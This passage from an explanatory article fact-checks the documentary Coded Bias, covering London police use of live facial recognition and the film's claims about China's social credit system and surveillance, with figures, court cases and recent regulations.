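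The judges also criticised Carlo's own statements. They accepted that she had experience of watching deployments but found that she had acted as an advocate and that much of her evidence was opinion. They excluded or gave no weight to large parts of it, and warned that irrelevant evidence wastes the court's time.

Several of the film's main objections remain undecided. The judges did not consider whether scanning crowds is necessary, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. They were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful, but the claimants had not brought a separate claim under equality law. They accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist at two places, which would be hard to reconcile with choosing names for each deployment. But they held that this concerned how officers applied the policy. They declined to "speculate" about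 permanent cameras.

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment an "important victory for public safety." Big Brother Watch said the lawsuit had already brought improvements, since the 2024 policy removed broad watchlist categories that had let the police include victims and associates of other people on the list. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and the group began raising money for the appeal.

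### How accurate the cameras are now

The Met's annual report for the year to September 2025 recorded about 3.1 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts, and 962 arrests. False alerts have become far rarer than in the trials:

| Period | Alerts | Known false alerts | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three trials, 2016–17 | 104 | 102 | 98% |
| Last six trials, 2018–19 | 42 | At least 14 | At least 33% |
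| Year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% |

Carlo's 98% figure is therefore badly out of date for the Met's system. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Rowley gives a similar count of 12 false alerts "last year" and says that none led to an arrest. The Met also reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including over 100 of sex offenders, and says that about 80% of Londoners support the cameras. A 2019 survey for London's police ethics panel found 57% support, with most people under 40 unconvinced.

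Campaigners now focus more on the scale of scanning. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. The figures in the Met's annual report work out at more than 3,000 scans for each arrest. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, offers what she calls an "alternative story" to that report. She writes that she is not opposed to technology as such.

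Race also remains a concern, because eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and the result depends partly on who walks past the cameras and who is on the watchlist. But if half of the people at risk of a false match had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts in only about one of every 18 years with ten false alerts.

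The Met relies on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory found that the Met's software performed similarly across ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds the force uses, which are normally 0.64 and at least 0.6. It found more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds, so the choice of threshold affects fairness as well as the number of alerts.

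Other police systems have performed worse. In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed bias in the software police use for retrospective searches, which compare a picture of a suspect with stored photographs (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). At one setting, the software returned false matches for 5.5% of Black people, 4% of Asian people, and 0.04% of white people. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

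The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is Britain's data protection regulator. It has audited facial recognition at five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. It called for clear oversight by senior officers and for checks on accuracy and bias.

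### Fixed cameras, police phones, and a promised law

Carlo says in the film that her "ultimate fear" is live facial recognition across Britain's network of about six million security cameras. The Met took a step toward this in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, where it mounted cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to make stops. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

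In June 2026 the Met announced similar cameras for Soho and the West End. Rowley argued that policing would fail if it could not keep up with criminals' use of technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Big Brother Watch urged the Met to wait for Parliament to legislate. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that by October the Met planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, from December.

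In November 2026 the Met also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph a suspect on a phone, without consent, and search for the face among a million custody images (Crow's Nest, *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…*, 2026). Officers had used handheld devices in Romford in 2019, but those searched watchlists of about 2,000 people. The larger collection makes a false match more likely, though officers scan one chosen person at a time instead of a crowd. Custody images also include people who have not been convicted, and in the film Carlo objects to the police keeping such pictures. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the new scans "intrusive."

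The Home Office closed a consultation on new rules for police biometrics in February 2026. According to Big Brother Watch, by April the government had promised to put a legal framework for facial recognition before Parliament and was also planning a fivefold increase in use of the technology. The group wants the law to restrict facial recognition to the most serious cases. Rowley has asked ministers and Parliament not to "over-regulate" it.

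## China: what the film says about social credit and surveillance

In one of the film's London scenes, a campaigner describes the police cameras as "China-style surveillance." Kantayya deals with China more directly in scenes from Hong Kong and the eastern city of Hangzhou. The speakers make four claims about the country, which PBS's captions record:

- Every citizen has a social credit score.
- Whatever a person says about the Communist Party affects that score and the scores of friends and family.
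- Anyone who wants internet service must submit to facial recognition.
- China is open about scoring people, while the United States is not.

One commentator calls the score "algorithmic obedience training." TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021) quotes the futurist Amy Webb, who argues that China is open about its scoring, while algorithms also score Americans without telling them and decide which prices and mortgages they see.

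A young woman in Hangzhou scans her face to buy groceries and praises social credit, but the captions omit her words. TNW quotes her as saying that "your face represents the state of your credit." She likes being able to trust people based on their scores, without spending time getting to know them. It is unclear which score she means. Hangzhou had a city score, but she may well have meant Sesame Credit, a commercial score run by an affiliate of Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou. The same affiliate also ran a popular face-payment service.

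Kantayya told Huck magazine (2021) that she included the segment as "kind of a Black Mirror episode inside of a documentary," referring to the British television series about technology gone wrong. In Martin's interview *Shalini Kantayya shows how sci-fi is becoming reality in her AI doc* (2020), she said China reflects where other countries could soon be "with no laws."

### Four systems under one name

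The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness, and the government applies it to much more than borrowing. In June 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, in which officials complained of unsafe food and medicine, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct. Under the plan, agencies would share records covering the whole of society, reward people and companies that kept their obligations, and punish those that didn't. The plan also covered government bodies and courts, and its main objectives did not include a score for each citizen.

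Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese law, told The Spectator that social credit is "more of an umbrella term" than one system. The film combines two parts of it with a company's product and with police surveillance, which is largely separate:

| System | Who runs it | Who is in it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | People and companies that have broken particular laws or defied court orders | Limits on travel, spending, jobs or business |
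| Local pilot scores | Some cities and counties | Residents of that place, in some schemes only volunteers | Mostly small rewards, with point deductions in some places |
| Sesame Credit | Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate | Users of its payment app who opt in | Waived deposits and other commercial benefits |
| Police surveillance | Police and security agencies | Potentially anyone | Identification, tracking, questioning or detention |

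Local scores varied a good deal. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, residents began with 1,000 points and lost five for a traffic ticket, as Simina Mistreanu reported in Foreign Policy in 2018. Hangzhou introduced its Qianjiang score in 2018, mainly to offer benefits such as cheaper public transport to residents who joined. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research center SCCEI, describes a study of another city, which the researchers call Meritown. They drew on its 2019 scoring regulation, 45 other policy documents and more than 100 interviews. Even this "national model" had its own local rules.

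### What happens to a blacklisted debtor

The courts' list of judgment defaulters is the best-known blacklist. Suppose a restaurant owner loses a lawsuit over a debt and doesn't pay. The creditor asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court orders the owner to pay and to report his assets. The court can also bar him from expensive purchases at this stage.

Being too poor to pay is not supposed to put him on the blacklist. According to the Yinchuan government's *Summary of Lists of Seriously Dishonest Entities*, the grounds are that a debtor:

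- can pay but refuses;
- obstructs enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats;
- evades it by hiding property or bringing sham lawsuits;
- breaks the rules on reporting assets;
- breaks a spending ban; or
- abandons a settlement without good reason.

If the court lists him, it publishes his name and the details of his case. He can't buy plane tickets, travel on the fastest trains, stay at better hotels, buy property, or pay for his children to attend expensive private schools. Other agencies may refuse him public funds or a civil service job. He can ask the court in writing to correct a mistake, and if it refuses, he can ask a higher court to reconsider.

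Once a debtor pays, the court has three working days to delete the entry. Credit China, the government's public website, has three working days from receiving the court's notice to take down the debtor's record. Some debtors who used violence or hid property stay listed for a fixed term, normally two years. The Supreme People's Court reported about 2.5 million new listings and about 2.8 million removals in 2024.

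A court puts the owner on a list for defying a judgment, and he never has a score. The rules for listing are published, although a judge may still apply them badly.

### How the four claims hold up

China does not give every citizen a social credit score. In *China's social credit score*, the German research institute MERICS states that no such score exists and describes the system as fragmented, barely digitalized and mainly concerned with businesses. One researcher told The Spectator that he saw a fax machine for the first time while studying the system. Official records contain people's dealings with the government, such as permits and licenses, and are not linked to the data held by shopping and social media companies.

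The filmmakers could have known this. In late 2018, more than a year before the premiere, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley wrote in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the system did not exist as people generally portrayed it. Horsley was correcting Vice President Mike Pence, who had called social credit an "Orwellian system" for controlling nearly all of life.

What the film says about political remarks, friends and family closely resembles an October 2015 post by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to *The truth about China's social credit system*, the ACLU warned of a score between 350 and 950 that would punish criticism of the government and hold people responsible for their friends and relatives. That range belongs to Sesame Credit, a private score that also took users' social connections into account. The ACLU seems to have mistaken a company's product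 for a government plan.

The claim has some basis, however. Some local schemes deducted points for online rumors or defamation, and officials could apply these categories to political speech. Blacklists can also affect critics. A court blacklisted the journalist Liu Hu after he lost a defamation case, and in 2017 he found he couldn't buy a plane ticket.

The private school ban affects a defaulter's children because it limits what the parent may buy, but it does not lower the child's score or put the child on the list. The national list of punishments also includes limits on continuing or resuming education, according to the *Explanation of the National Basic List of Punishment Measures for Dishonesty* (2025) from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Those limits apparently apply to people who evade military service.

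The film's claim about face scans for internet service exaggerates a real rule. Since December 1, 2019, Chinese phone companies have had to scan the faces of customers who register a new SIM card in a shop and compare the scans with their identity documents. The rule did not require a scan from everyone already online, but most Chinese apps need a phone number, so new users would find the scan hard to avoid. The scan does not by itself track customers afterwards.

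Webb is right that the Chinese government announced its plans and publishes its blacklists. But it is much less open about police databases, and Liu learned that he was blacklisted when he tried to buy a ticket. In a 2018 survey by the political scientist Genia Kostka, only 7% of respondents knew that they were part of a local government scheme. Webb also overlooks American credit reports in her comparison, which people have a legal right to see and dispute, though she has a stronger case about the hidden scores that companies use to target advertising and set prices.

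### Hong Kong and Xinjiang

The Hong Kong scenes come from the 2019 pro-democracy protests. Protesters point lasers at cameras and spray-paint a lens black outside a Chinese government office, while a news report describes police using facial recognition to track down dissidents. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and the mainland's social credit system did not apply there.

The protesters' fear of facial recognition was reasonable. The film states as fact that the police used it on them, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that the police had access to software that could match faces in video, but did not establish that officers had used it on the protesters.

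Kantayya leaves out Xinjiang, the region in northwestern China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used. The app was connected to a central database, which flagged people for officers to investigate. It could flag someone for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, or having little contact with neighbors. Officers sent some of the people flagged to detention camps.

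Police elsewhere in China also searched for Uyghurs by their appearance. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run software that checked about 500,000 times in a month whether residents were Uyghurs. This case would have suited the film's argument better than social credit does, because it combines face classification, ethnic discrimination and state power. Improving the software's accuracy would only have made it better at singling out Uyghurs.

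Josh Chin and Liza Lin of The Wall Street Journal wrote about Xinjiang and Hangzhou in their book *Surveillance State*. In The China Project's interview *The age of state surveillance*, one of them says the state holds a "terrifyingly dystopian stick" but also offers "a pretty appealing carrot" of convenience and safety. The Hangzhou woman describes the benefits, but without Xinjiang the viewer sees little of the coercion.

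### Does the public approve?

Her enthusiasm was common, at least in surveys. Kostka's team surveyed 2,209 people online in early 2018, and 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral, and 1% disapproved. Richer, better-educated and urban respondents were the most favorable. Most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, so many of them may have been thinking of waived deposits rather than court blacklists. The survey did not reach people who were not online.

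People may also hesitate to criticize a government program in a survey. Political scientists measure this reluctance with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements in a list they agree with but not which ones. The researchers add a sensitive statement to some people's lists and compare the average counts to estimate how many people agree with it. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% under direct questioning but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. They did not ask about social credit, so their result can't correct Kostka's figure of 1% disapproval, but it is a reason to doubt that figure.

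In an experiment, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao found that telling Chinese students how the government could use social credit for repression lowered their support for it. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that the idea was popular in 2018, but weaker evidence that people would accept its harsher uses once they understood them.

### The rules since the film

Many of the system's problems have come from local officials punishing whatever they disliked. MERICS warned in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that "credit" could become an arbitrary term with disproportionate punishments attached. The central government had begun to address this in December 2020, when the State Council told agencies to base listings and punishments on law or national policy and to protect people's rights. The Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2025), a Chongqing district office, has since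 recirculated this guidance.

In November 2022, several agencies published a draft social credit law. Daum told Pearls and Irritations, in *China just announced a new social credit law. Here’s what it means*, that the draft did not reflect "a major sea change at all." NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* described the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026) reproduces an official preview of the legislature's 2026 agenda. The preview doesn't name the law, but the agenda also contains backup projects that the preview leaves out.

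The government has relied on policy documents instead. In March 2025 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued 23 measures calling for more uniform rules, wider data sharing, and easier ways for people to restore their credit. The same month, the NDRC and the central bank updated the national list of punishments. The list has 14 kinds, and public agencies may not impose others unless a law or central policy authorizes them.

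A new edition of the punishment list came out in March 2026, and new rules on restoring credit took effect in April. Yicai's *Promoting Honesty with More Effective Incentives* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese business newspaper, presents the list as a way to stop local officials from expanding punishments and to keep one lapse from affecting a person for life. In July the financial regulator limited its blacklist to serious violations and promised notice, a chance to respond, and a way to seek early removal, as Zhang and Li (2026) reported in *Financial Regulator Standardizes Blacklist Management*.

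Some of the changes are stricter. Under rules in force since December 1, 2026, the statistics bureau can publicly name a company for up to three years, instead of one, for falsifying data. Such a company must now wait a year rather than six months before applying to restore its credit, and its name stays public during an appeal, according to Wang (2026), in *China Further Improves Disclosure of Serious Statistical Dishonesty*.

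In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank also published a list of more than 200 rewards for trustworthy people and organizations. *Two Departments Set Out Incentives for Keeping Trust* (Wei, 2026) gives examples such as fewer inspections, easier air travel and membership benefits on internet platforms. One reward is extra points or a higher grade in public credit evaluations, so some official scoring continues, but there is still no single national score.

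### Guo Bing and the face recognition rules

Chinese citizens have also challenged facial recognition in court. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a safari park in 2019 and agreed to enter by fingerprint. When the park switched to face scans that autumn, he sued. A district court awarded him 1,038 yuan, about $160, in November 2020 and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeals court told it to delete his fingerprints too. But the courts treated the case mainly as a breach of contract and refused to strike down the park's notices requiring biometric entry.

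A national privacy law followed in November 2021, and specific rules on facial recognition took effect on June 1, 2025. An organization must now have a specific purpose and a real need to scan faces, and assess the risks beforehand. It generally can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would work, which is close to what Guo and the Brooklyn tenants wanted. The rules also forbid face-scanning devices in hotel rooms, public changing rooms and toilets. An organization that stores data on 100,000 faces must register with the authorities.

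The film's description of access to data as "unfettered" is too simple in the case of companies, which these rules restrict, but the rules restrict the state much less. They allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to reliably check the police. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no way to challenge a police database that is comparable to the lawsuit Guo won against a safari park.

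### Is the segment a fair mirror?

Kantayya defends the segment by saying it is about viewers in democracies and how little they question similar technology at home. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because the Houston and Brooklyn cases show American institutions scoring and watching people who had little say in it. Webb's remark also discourages viewers from treating surveillance as a purely Chinese problem.

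Viewers could not have known that the segment was partly fictional. A reviewer for *The Psychologist* took it literally and wrote that people in China earn a social credit score that decides their access to services. *Social Credit in China* (2021), from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, argues that such "Black Mirror" versions distract from the system's real dangers. A viewer who learns that the score doesn't exist might also wrongly conclude that there is little to worry about.

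A critic for the Iowa magazine Little Village admired the film but had a different criticism, that Kantayya sometimes confused flaws in how AI learns from data with the political motives of a surveillance state. The film does connect the two by placing Buolamwini's remark that accurate software would still help surveillance just before the social credit segment. That argument is sound, but the score Kantayya uses to illustrate it does not exist.
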